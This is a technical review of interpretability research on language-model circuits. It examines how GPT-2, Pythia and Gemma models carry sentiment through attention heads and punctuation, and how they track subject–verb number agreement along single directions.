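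Since "movie" is a neutral word, an earlier component must have written sentiment at its position. When the researchers patched the paths into 8.5 and 9.2, they found two heads, 7.1 and 7.5, that attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and the verb. Patching 7.1 along these paths changed the logit difference by 7%, and patching 7.5 by 4%. The researchers found no such effect when they ran the same test at other token positions. A lower threshold added three weaker heads, for a total of nine.

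| Heads | Reads from | Writes to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | adjective and verb | second "movie" |
| 8.5, 9.10 | second "movie" | final "is" |
| 9.2 | adjective and second "movie" | final "is" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | adjective and verb | final "is" |

Heads in layers 6 and 7 write to "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 then read from it. When Tigges and colleagues patched the combined output of all the heads in a layer, it affected the model's answer only at the second "movie". The answer didn't depend on any component's output at the adjective or the verb, so the sentiment that the heads read there must come more or less directly from the words' embeddings. This is possible because "horrible" always means something bad in the template.

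The effects of heads 7.1 and 7.5 add up to only about 11%, though this leaves out the third head that reads from "movie". The route through "movie" seems to supplement the direct route, and GPT-2 small could probably complete most of these reviews without it.

### How much of the circuit runs along the direction

Tigges and colleagues connected the circuit to the sentiment direction by patching the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb, first along that direction alone and then along all directions. Patching the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of predictions and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%, while patching all directions flipped 97% and reduced it by 75%.

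The flip rates understate the direction's importance. The logit-difference percentages appear to use the same scale as the earlier patching experiments, where a prediction flips at 50%. (If 75% meant that a quarter of the difference remained, 97% of predictions could hardly have flipped.) Patching the direction moves the average prompt barely past 50%, while patching everything moves nearly all prompts past it. The changes in logit difference give a fairer comparison, and by that measure the direction accounts for 54.8/75, or 73%, of what the circuit uses from the two words.

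The circuit may also use information outside the direction, which could explain the other 27%. Patching the full activation transfers everything about a word, including which word it is. A head that copied "horrible" from the review to the answer would help with the task without representing sentiment. Sentiment might also occupy more than one dimension.

But an inaccurate estimate of a single direction would produce the same gap. Under the c² approximation from the previous section, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the best one, about 31 degrees away from it, would give a share of 73%. The DAS and k-means directions in GPT-2 small are further apart than that. Tigges and colleagues don't say which of their directions they used here, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

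It also shows only that the heads mostly read the sentiment direction at the adjective and the verb. To find out whether 7.1 and 7.5 write along the same direction at "movie", and whether 8.5 reads it there, the researchers would have had to repeat the comparison at that word. They also don't report the circuit's faithfulness, so it isn't clear how well the nine heads do the task by themselves.

### Neurons that respond to negation

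The film-review template contains no negations, so studying its circuit can't show how negation reverses a word's projection onto the sentiment direction. To study this, Tigges and colleagues compared the output vectors of MLP neurons with that direction. In GPT-2 small, most of these vectors are nearly perpendicular to it, but a few have unusually large positive or negative cosine similarities with it.

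They looked up some of these neurons on Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts on which a neuron is most active. Several respond to negation or contrast:

- L3N1605 (neuron 1605 in layer 3) is active on "hesitate" after a negation.
- L5N671 is active on negative words that follow a contraction such as "didn't" or "doesn't".
- L6N828 seems to be active on "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative.
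- L6N1237 is strongly active on "but" after "not bad".

The researchers then traced L3N1605 back through the network by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". They calculated how much each earlier component contributed to the difference in the neuron's input. The main contributors were heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and the MLP in layer 2. Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not" but doesn't attend to "always", so its output signals whether there is a negation. Only a few of the MLP's neurons contributed much. One of them, L2N1154, is active on negations such as "no" and "don't". It is also active on "hesitate" in "I would always hesitate", but in "I would not hesitate" it is active on "not" and inactive on "hesitate".

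This explains how the model could change the projection at a negated word. An early head detects the negation, neurons combine that information with the word, and a neuron in layer 3 writes along the sentiment direction. The timing also fits, since the projections of "fail" and "doubt" change sign after the first few layers. But the evidence is a set of hand-picked examples, which Tigges and colleagues call anecdotal. They didn't ablate L3N1605 to see whether the projection at "hesitate" stayed negative, or measure how much of the reversal in their 27 negation examples these neurons account for.

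The negation neurons also show how much a circuit depends on the task researchers use to find it. A circuit for "The film was not bad" would presumably include some of these neurons, while the nine-head circuit contains no MLP neurons. Both circuits could still use the same direction, because the heads in the nine-head circuit read sentiment from a word's activation whether it came from the embedding or from a neuron that had corrected it.

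### A story about two people in Pythia-2.8b

The second task requires the model to keep track of who feels what. In the prompt, Carl hates parties and avoids them, while Jack loves parties and joins them. Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". The researchers compared the logits of "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model they tested that could do the task.

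Path patching from the output identified five main heads: 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5. At the last token, "very", these heads read mostly from the two tokens before it, the repeated name "Jack" and the word "feels". Neither token reveals whether Jack likes parties, so the researchers looked at what heads read at those positions. The most important source was the comma after "Jack loves parties". The sentiment therefore passes through two intermediate positions on its way to the answer:

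"loves" → comma → repeated "Jack" and "feels" → "very" → answer

Head 12.17 is by far the most important of the heads that only perform the middle step, reading the comma and writing to the name and "feels". Three of the five main heads (12.2, 14.4 and 20.10) perform both the middle and last steps. An attention head runs at every token position, so the same head can read the comma when it runs at "Jack" and read "Jack" when it runs at "very". Head 22.5 reads almost entirely from "feels". Head 17.19 reads from the name, "feels", and the full stops that end the two sentences about parties.

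Tigges and colleagues patched the paths into heads 12.2 and 12.17 from each earlier position to check that the comma itself mattered. The paths from the commas had the largest effect. The 2024 paper says these heads relied "primarily" on the comma, while the 2023 preprint says "partially".

Part of the circuit is missing from this description, because a head in layer 12 can read only what layers 0 to 11 have written. If 12.2 reads sentiment from the repeated name when it runs at "very", then something in layer 11 or earlier must have written that sentiment there, but the identified heads are all in layer 12 or later.

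The researchers also leave open how the model picks the right comma. Of the two sentences about parties, a head at the second "Jack" has to attend to the comma in Jack's sentence, not the one in Carl's. The comma must therefore carry information about whose preference it follows as well as the preference itself, and a sentiment direction can supply only the preference.

### Comparing the commas with the words before them

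*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reason to expect sentence summaries at punctuation, which is that in a model that reads from left to right, the full stop is the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. BERT-like models have a special token for classifying a text, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that punctuation serves a similar purpose in models without one.

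To measure how much the punctuation matters, they ran Pythia-2.8b on pairs of stories in which "loves" and "hates" had changed places. They patched value vectors and kept all attention weights at their original values, so that the heads couldn't simply attend less to the patched commas. They ran three versions:

- Patching the words before each comma ("Jack loves parties"), while holding the punctuation at its original values, reduced the logit difference by 38%.
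- Patching only the two commas and two full stops reduced it by 37%. (The preprint describes this result as coming from the commas alone.)
- Patching all the value vectors reduced it by 75%.

In this model, the words and the punctuation contribute about equally, and their effects add up almost exactly to the total. Tigges and colleagues conclude that half of the phrases' effect on the answer passes through the punctuation. They repeated the experiment in six other models, where the results fit this pattern less closely. The last column of the table is the effect of the punctuation divided by the effect of patching everything.

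| Model | Words before commas | Punctuation | Everything | Punctuation as a share of everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8b | −38% | −37% | −75% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −46% | −68% | −152% | 45% |
| Mistral-7b | −16% | −100% | −155% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −68% | −42% | −152% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −42% | −52% | −120% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −71% | −72% | −181% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −32% | −36% | −145% | 25% |

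Punctuation matters in all seven models. In Mistral-7b, its effect is about six times that of the words before the commas. Only in Pythia-2.8b do the separate effects of the punctuation and those words add up to the total effect. In the other six models, they leave between 21% and 53% of the total unexplained.

Some of this remainder probably comes from the second half of each sentence. The stories say that Jack loves parties "and joins them whenever possible", so they express each preference twice. As the paper describes the experiment, the first version patches only the words before the comma. The full stop comes after both halves, so it can hold sentiment from each. The comparison therefore somewhat favours the punctuation, because it patches every position where a summary could be but only some of the words that express the preference. The effects may also not add up because later layers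 respond nonlinearly.

These patches also replaced entire value vectors, so they show that punctuation carries information about who likes parties, but not that this information lies along the sentiment direction.

### Summaries and distance

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the model depends more on summaries when the original words are further away. They used shorter sentences like "John loves parties." and inserted irrelevant text after each one, for example about the colour of John's hat. They then patched the value vectors at the full stops and, separately, at the words before them, and divided the first effect by the second.

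| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of words |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no tokens in between, the full stops had less than a third of the effect of the words, but with 22 tokens in between, they had 15% more effect than the words. The researchers suggest that summaries may matter even more in models that read longer texts.

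The trend is consistent, but it rests on four data points and distances of at most 22 tokens, while current models read texts of many thousands of tokens. The paper gives only the ratios, which don't show whether the full stops became more important or the words less so. As well as increasing the distance, the inserted text adds further mentions of the person ("He has a red hat"), and the model could store the preference at those tokens too.

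### Commas in real reviews

The experiments on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank connect the summaries to the direction. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then, in every layer, they replaced either the activations or only their projections onto the DAS direction with averages.

| What they averaged | Where | Change in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
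| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment direction | All tokens | −71% | 62% |
| Random directions | All tokens | less than 1% | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction | Commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Whole activation | Commas only | −17% | 81% |

According to the paper, nearly half of the direction's contribution to accuracy passes through the commas. Removing the direction everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 percentage points, and removing it only at commas lowers it by 18, which is 47% of the full drop. The preprint gives the same results relative to chance. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the two drops are 76% (38/50) and 36% (18/50) of the model's advantage over guessing, and their ratio is again 47%.

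The share is only 18/71, or 25%, when measured by the logit difference. The two measures differ because the commas matter more in some reviews than in others. If the logit difference had fallen by 18% in every review, it would have kept its sign and no prediction would have changed. For accuracy to fall by 18 points, the logit difference must have disappeared in some reviews and fallen little or not at all in others. "Nearly half" is correct for accuracy, but a quarter is a better estimate of how much of the signal depends on the commas.

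Contributions from positions along the same route don't add up to 100%, so neither figure means that the remaining share belongs to other positions. Suppose that in some review all the sentiment passes from an adjective to a comma and then to the final token. Removing the direction at any one of these three positions would destroy the whole signal, so each would seem to account for 100% of it. The researchers don't report what happens when they remove the direction everywhere except at the commas.

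Replacing the whole activation at each comma with its average lowers accuracy by 19 points, and removing only the sentiment direction lowers it by 18. So almost everything at the commas that the model needs for this task appears to lie along that direction. The other dimensions must contain plenty of information about the sentence, but losing it makes little difference to the classification. These totals alone can't rule out that the two interventions cause errors on different reviews and have similar effects by coincidence.

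The comparison also makes it less likely that the DAS direction works through a normally inactive pathway. If it did, changing that one dimension could do more damage than replacing the entire activation, but here it didn't.

The direction accounts for nearly all of the effect at the commas, compared with about 73% at the adjective and verb in GPT-2 small. The models and methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a difference would make sense, because an adjective's activation has to represent a particular word as well as its sentiment, while a comma has no meaning of its own that could influence the answer.

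### What the researchers did not trace

In GPT-2 small, the researchers know which heads write to "movie" but didn't test whether these heads write along the sentiment direction. In Pythia-2.8b, they found heads that read sentiment from commas and know that the direction matters there, but they didn't work out in detail which components write the sentiment. To show that a model uses a direction, one would want to identify the components that write along it and establish that it matters, for the same task in the same model.

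Tigges and colleagues also focused on attention heads and examined MLPs only through the negation neurons. MLPs can't move sentiment from a word to a comma, but they could change the information a head has moved there, for example by combining the sentiment of two clauses joined by "but". The researchers acknowledge that they probably missed parts of the circuits, perhaps because many components each contribute a little.

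Another possible reason is self-repair, in which spare components take over from disabled ones. In the comma experiments, a head that can't read sentiment from a comma, or a later head, may still read it from the adjective. The loss of 18 points would then understate what the commas normally contribute. In the experiments on the mood story, frozen attention weights prevented heads from shifting their attention to other tokens, but later heads and MLPs could still respond to the changed content. The researchers didn't test for self-repair, which they could have done by checking whether any remaining head's direct effect on the output increased after the ablation.

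The model may be able to compensate in part because it has partly separate heads for words and for summaries. When the researchers patched the phrases and the commas separately in Pythia-2.8b, some heads responded mainly to the phrases, others mainly to the commas, and one strongly to both. The researchers suggest that reading summaries may be a separate ability from attending to words with strong sentiment.

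### Later work on punctuation

Several later studies support the idea that punctuation stores information about the preceding text. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text preceding a token from that token's activations at all layers. In every model they examined, from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best for punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst for nouns. The result for determiners doesn't fit the idea of a clause summary very well, because "the" usually comes at the beginning of a phrase. Perhaps tokens with little meaning of their own have more room for context.

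Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the input of four models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong-4k, which hides facts in long texts. This is weak evidence that the models store information at punctuation, because text without punctuation is also harder to parse, and that alone could lower accuracy.

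Other researchers have used punctuation to improve models. *SepLLM* (2024) compresses each segment of a text into the separator that follows it, and the resulting models could usually still retrieve a planted fact from a long text. *Think in Sentences* (2026) reports that adding extra delimiters at sentence boundaries helps models considerably more than adding the same number at random positions. These results show that separators can hold a lot of information when engineers arrange for it, but they are weaker evidence about what an unmodified model stores there.

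The most direct tests concern logical reasoning. Chauhan and Geiger reported in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* that the model collects crucial information about rules and sentences at full stops. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the work to a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they tested whether the activations at full stops and question marks were necessary by setting them to zero, and whether they were sufficient by setting all the others to zero.

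The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in DeepSeek, and none in Gemma. The GPT-2 result partly reflects the question mark's position. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient, but it is also the last token of the question, where the model presumably forms its answer. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

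A second experiment avoids this problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different text and asked about a fact that only the other text contained. GPT-2 was most likely to answer according to the other text when they made the swap at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the share of such answers jumped from just over 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. Swapping the activations of the whole first sentence except its full stop worked well in the early layers, but in both models it stopped working at about the layer where swapping the full stop worked best, as one would expect if information moves from the words to the full stop in the first few layers. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

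Gemma is puzzling because Tigges and colleagues found that patching punctuation reduced the logit difference by 42% in Gemma-2b and 52% in Gemma-7b. The two teams may have used different generations of the model, since Chauhan and colleagues cite the report on Gemma 2. Chauhan and colleagues also fine-tuned their model and gave it a different task. They suggest that Gemma's larger context window, or its training by distillation from another model, may explain why it differs from GPT-2.

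The later work confirms that some models store information about a clause or sentence at the punctuation that follows it, but how much they depend on it varies widely by model and task. Chauhan and colleagues intervened on whole activations, so their results don't show whether the stored information lies along a single direction. For sentiment, the evidence that it does is still the comparison of 18 and 19 points in Pythia-2.8b.

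## Subject number: an attention head writes a direction that neurons read

For sentiment, researchers found a direction and a set of attention heads, but they didn't show that the heads write along the direction. The connection between direction and circuit is clearer for subject number, meaning whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, one attention head writes the number along a single direction, and later neurons respond by favouring "is" or "are". A study of Pythia-1b found a similar arrangement and tracked how it developed during training.

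The task is subject–verb agreement. Researchers test it with minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the number of the subject:

- "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is".
- "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are".

The noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular in both prompts, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "is" both times. A rule based on the last few words wouldn't work either, because any amount of text can separate a subject from its verb.

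*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into three steps. The model has to register the number at the subject, use attention heads to move it to the token before the verb, and raise the score of the matching verb form.

### The signal and its readers in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used sentences with a relative clause after the subject, such as one about an "executive that embarrassed" someone, where the next word is "has" or "have". They patched activations from one prompt of a pair into the run on the other. In early layers, patching the residual stream at the subject noun strongly shifted the verb towards the patched number. At the last token, the attention block in layer 13 had a large effect, most of which came from head 7 (L13H7). Another head,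 L17H4, also favoured the correct verb, while L17H7 favoured the wrong one.

L17H4 attends mostly to the subject noun. L13H7, which matters more, spreads its attention broadly over the sentence. It may still be able to read the subject's number because the number is no longer only at the noun. The patching results show that the word "that" and the verb after it pick up the number in the middle layers, much as commas pick up sentiment. Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't test whether L13H7 reads the number from those words.

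To see what L13H7 writes, they applied principal component analysis to its outputs at the last token. The first principal component clearly separated singular from plural subjects. Principal component analysis doesn't use labels, and the prompts also differ in their nouns and verbs, so the head's output apparently varies mainly with the subject's number.

They then looked for neurons that respond to this output. In MLP13, the MLP that follows the layer-13 attention block, neuron 2069 contributes the most to the logit difference. Gemma's neurons are gated, which means that each has two sets of input weights. For an input x, the neuron's value is

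g(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where g is close to zero for negative inputs and roughly equal to its input for large positive ones. The first factor therefore determines whether the neuron is on, and the second determines its sign. A GPT-2 neuron can barely go below zero, but a gated neuron can take large negative values, so it can push the output either way. When neuron 2069 is positive, it raises "are" and "were". When it is negative, it raises "is", "has" and "was", along with some unrelated tokens and a few plural verbs from other languages.

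The dot product of L13H7's output with this neuron's w_in is positive when the subject is plural and negative when it is singular, so the head pushes the neuron towards the correct verb in both cases. Three neurons in MLP16 show a similar pattern. Neuron 1138 in MLP17 responds through its gate instead. L13H7's output closes the gate after a singular subject and opens it after a plural one, and the neuron then promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as the Italian "avevano".

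This evidence covers both how the head writes the signal and how the neuron reads it. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà calculated the dot products with the head's whole output and didn't report how closely neuron 2069's input weights align with the first principal component. They also didn't patch the path from L13H7 to the neuron, or ablate the neuron to measure how much the model depends on it. The first component separates the two classes, but the rest of the head's output could also carry some information about number.

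### From English to Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the search with Spanish sentences built from nouns and verbs that GPT-4 suggested. The same three heads stood out. L13H7 and L17H4 again favoured the correct verb, L17H7 again favoured the wrong one, and MLP13 again had the largest total effect of any MLP. The main difference was that MLP17, which contains the neuron for non-English plurals, contributed more than in English. So the two languages share a signal but partly differ in the neurons that read it.

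To test whether the direction itself carries over, they steered the model on Spanish sentences with the principal component they had found in English. They added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at L13H7's output on the last token, having chosen the multiple on separate validation sentences. Adding it after singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs on average, and subtracting it after plural subjects made it prefer singular ones.

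In one example, the model's ten most likely next tokens included "era", "es" and "fue", which are singular forms of "to be". After steering, the plurals "son" and "eran" replaced them, while most of the other tokens, such as "de" and "en", remained. This suggests that the intervention changed the verb's number with little effect on the rest of the prediction. As with any steering experiment, though, the added vector may have been larger than anything the head produces by itself.

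Two other models gave similar results, although the researchers tested them less thoroughly. In Gemma 7B, patching identified head L22H6, whose first principal component also separates singular from plural. In Gemma 2 2B, a model from the next generation, the corresponding head is L19H3. Of these two models, the researchers repeated the steering experiment only in Gemma 2 2B. On average, steering reversed the model's preference for the plural verb after plural subjects, but only weakened its preference for the singular verb after singular subjects.

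Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared 29 languages in six models from five families. They prompted the models with "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". For each language, they patched every head in turn and recorded how far this restored the correct ending, then correlated these results between languages. The models used similar heads for languages that conjugate their verbs. The heads for English were more like those for these languages in the third person singular, where English verbs take an ending, than in the other persons.

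This extends the Spanish result to many more languages, but only for the location of the heads. Gidi and colleagues didn't look for a direction or study the MLPs. They also compared absolute effects in their main analysis, so a head that helps in one language and hinders in another would count as shared.

### How Yao and colleagues measure a circuit

Yao and colleagues studied Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with 8 heads each. They also studied ten versions of Pythia-410m, a smaller model with 24 layers, trained with different random seeds. Pythia's developers saved each model at many points during training, so the researchers could look for the circuit at several stages.

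Their prompts resemble "The guard near the doctors". They used 400 minimal pairs to find components and another 192 to evaluate them. Let b be one prompt of a pair (the base) and s the other (the source), with correct verbs v_b and v_s. The agreement gap is the average log-probability of v_b minus that of v_s:

G_b = average of [log p(v_b | b) − log p(v_s | b)]

G_s = average of [log p(v_b | s) − log p(v_s | s)]

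For a single pair of verbs, this equals the logit difference. A model that has learned agreement has a positive G_b and a negative G_s. For a set of components C, the researchers then define

Necessity(C) = (G_b − G_avg) / G_b

Sufficiency(C) = (G_b − G_patch) / (G_b − G_s)

where G_avg is the gap on the base prompt after they replace C's activations with their average, and G_patch is the gap after they replace them with the activations from the source prompt.

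The fully trained Pythia-1b has G_b = 3.48 and G_s = −3.48, which means the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Averaging the output of its most important head lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48 = 67%. Copying in the head's output from the source prompt gives a gap of −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96 = 68%.

Necessity and sufficiency are measured on different scales. A necessity of 100% means that the model has no preference left, while a sufficiency of 50% is enough to bring the average preference to zero. Because the rest of the model stays intact, "sufficient" here doesn't mean that the components can do the task alone, as it would in a test of faithfulness.

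### The circuit changes after the model has learned the task

At step 512 of 143,000, all the models still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, the ten small models chose the right verb for both prompts of a pair in a median of 96.9% of pairs. By the end of training, that median had fallen to 91.7%. Pythia-1b fell from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period, and all its remaining errors occurred when the other noun differed in number from the subject.

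The circuit changed after step 2,000, even though performance barely did. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject by an estimate of how much each one supports the correct verb (its activation times the gradient of the agreement gap). They then counted how many top-ranked neurons were needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. The table shows these counts, along with the leading head at the start and end of this period. The counts are partly interpolated because the researchers tested only powers of two.

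| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 | Leading head at 2,000 | Leading head at 143,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410m, seed 0 | 766 | 15 | 14 | 12 | L22H11 | L22H11 |
| 410m, seed 1 | 462 | 22 | 12 | 6 | L19H15 | L19H15 |
| 410m, seed 2 | 345 | 29 | 23 | 48 | L23H10 | L21H9 |
| 410m, seed 3 | 491 | 14 | 12 | 30 | L23H11 | L23H0 |
| 410m, seed 4 | 446 | 160 | 35 | 255 | L17H8 | L22H6 |
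| 410m, seed 5 | 477 | 178 | 58 | 29 | L20H15 | L20H15 |
| 410m, seed 6 | 569 | 15 | 9 | 8 | L21H6 | L22H4 |
| 410m, seed 7 | 473 | 17 | 16 | 14 | L17H3 | L17H3 |
| 410m, seed 8 | 467 | 14 | 15 | 14 | L22H7 | L16H13 |
| 410m, seed 9 | 472 | 24 | 36 | 58 | L23H1 | L16H14 |
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 21 | 41 | 31 | L15H7 | L13H7 |

In every run, several hundred neurons handled the task at first, and in most runs a few dozen or fewer were enough by step 18,000. Between then and the end of training, the number needed fell in five of the eleven runs, stayed the same in one and rose in five.

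Seeds 3 and 4 depart furthest from the pattern. Training loss rose suddenly around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4, and their neuron counts jumped at the same points. Seed 3 kept its ability to choose the right verb, and its circuit then shrank again. Seed 4 lost much of that ability and relearned it, but training ended before its circuit could shrink again. Both seeds also replaced nearly all their neurons. None of seed 3's 12 neurons from step 50,000 are in its final set, and only one of seed 4's 35 is. In the other runs where the count rose, the circuit mostly kept its old neurons and added new ones. In Pythia-1b, for instance, 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were still in the set at the end.

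These counts cover only the subject position. In Pythia-1b, the heads at first read the number almost entirely from the subject, but by the end L13H7 also read it from the preposition, where the effect was about half as large as at the subject (0.18 against 0.38). The fall from 555 neurons to 31 therefore overstates how much the whole circuit shrank.

The heads changed as well. The table gives the lower of necessity and sufficiency for the three most important heads in Pythia-1b.

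| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

L13H7 gradually took over from L15H7, and neurons whose effect had mostly passed through L15H7 came to act mostly through L13H7. Yao and colleagues showed this by measuring each neuron's sufficiency with and without a given head held fixed, and attributing the difference to the path through that head. Among the small models, the leading head changed in six of ten runs, and no run had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

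In an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also found stable performance despite changing parts. They searched Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the smallest circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on four tasks, including agreement and the sentences about Mary and John. Models of different sizes learned each task after about the same amount of training data. Larger models tended to have larger circuits (the correlation was 0.72 for agreement). Individual heads sometimes lost their roles. In Pythia-160m, one head copied names between about 4 billion and 30 billion tokens of training, then suddenly stopped.

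Tigges and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the algorithm stays the same, but they tested this only on the sentences about Mary and John. For those sentences, they measured how strongly each step of the algorithm depended on the expected types of head, and these measures remained steady while individual heads joined and left the circuit. For agreement, they tracked only which components were in the circuit and how many there were, which doesn't establish that the algorithm for agreement is stable.

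### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit for the final version of Pythia-1b. They started with L13H7 and 21 neurons, most of them from the gradient-based ranking, and dropped the three neurons whose removal made the least difference. The remaining 18 neurons have two functions.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and respond to plural nouns. One in layer 5, for example, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. They mark only the plural, which would fit the early checkpoints, where the models always chose singular verbs.

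Eight of the neurons are at the last token, in layers 14 and 15, after the head. Three of these favour the correct verb. One is active after plural subjects and raises "are", "were" and "have", and the other two are active after singular subjects. The remaining five work against the correct verb, and averaging all five raises the agreement gap by 25%. Gemma 2B also has an attention head that works against agreement.

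Averaging the whole circuit removes 78% of the agreement gap, and patching it gives a sufficiency of 83%. When the researchers intervened on L13H7 together with every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, averaging removed 83% of the gap and patching gave a sufficiency of 88%. They also left the circuit alone and replaced the activations of all those other neurons with ones from a prompt with the opposite number. The gap was then 3.54, slightly above its normal value.

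The circuit also works for sentences unlike those used to find it. Its sufficiency is 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, 82% with new subjects, and 85% with new verbs. Sufficiency falls to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons at the last token may work only when that token is a noun.

The small size partly reflects what Yao and colleagues chose to leave out. They excluded the MLP in layer 0 at the subject, because averaging it damages predictions generally, and they suspect that this MLP is what first computes the number. They also left out L15H2 and the neurons at the preposition, although both carry some of the signal. They chose some neurons by hand and describe the result as a sparse account of one route, not the complete mechanism. (Earlier researchers had found agreement circuits of up to about 250 nodes using sparse autoencoders,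 which split activations into a large set of learned features.)

### A one-dimensional channel

The last experiment tests whether the number passes through L13H7 along one direction. Before the head's output matrix is applied, the output is a vector of 256 numbers. Yao and colleagues used DAS to find the direction v in this space whose patching changes the verb most. They then compared three ways of averaging, where x is the head's vector on a given prompt and m is its average:

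- Everything: x′ = m
- Only the direction: x′ = x + (v·m − v·x) v
- Everything except the direction: x′ = m + (v·x − v·m) v

They made the corresponding comparison for patching.

| Part of L13H7's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The DAS direction | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The direction has a slightly larger effect than the whole head because the other 255 dimensions work weakly against agreement. The two contributions nearly sum to the whole head's effect: 70.9 − 4.5 = 66.4 and 71.5 − 3.3 = 68.2. Since the output matrix W_O is linear, changing the head's vector along v changes the residual stream along a single direction, W_O v.

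The DAS direction is unlikely to work through a normally inactive pathway here. If L13H7 normally carried the number in its other dimensions, averaging them would have lowered the agreement gap, but it raised the gap slightly, from 3.48 to 3.64. Averaging along v removed most of the gap. By the standards set out for showing that a model uses a direction, this is stronger evidence than any experiment on the sentiment direction provides.

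The key head in both studies is called L13H7, but this is a coincidence, and the evidence about each head applies only to its own model. Gemma 2B and Pythia-1b have different weights and come from different developers. The order of the heads within a layer is also arbitrary, so swapping two heads along with their weights would change their labels but not the model's behaviour. Ferrando and Costa-jussà showed that the head's output in Gemma 2B reaches particular neurons with the right sign, but they didn't show that the rest of the output is irrelevant. Yao and colleagues did show this in Pythia-1b, but didn't report whether the eight neurons after the head read along v. Running each team's test on the other's model would provide the missing evidence.

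### Several routes in GPT-2

In GPT-2, the evidence for one dominant route is much weaker. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, searched each attention block and each MLP for a subset of its weights whose output splits into two clusters, one for singular subjects and one for plural. In GPT-2 small, they found such a subset in most attention layers. Ablating the subset in layer 6's attention block caused the clearest drop in performance, while ablating random subsets of the same size there had no effect.

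Most of these layers can therefore compute the number without individually having much effect on the verb. Either the model doesn't use what they compute, or it has several routes and can lose one with little effect. Ablating one block at a time can't distinguish these possibilities. In GPT-2 medium, the same method failed to find an agreement circuit, which might also be due to redundancy.

Other searches in GPT-2 small point to different heads. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) uses four heads, in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, that attend from a verb to its subject more often than a simple rule based on position would predict. But these heads were selected for their attention from the verb, and the model has to predict the verb's form before it reaches that position. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, patched each head in turn and found the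 largest effect in layer 11.

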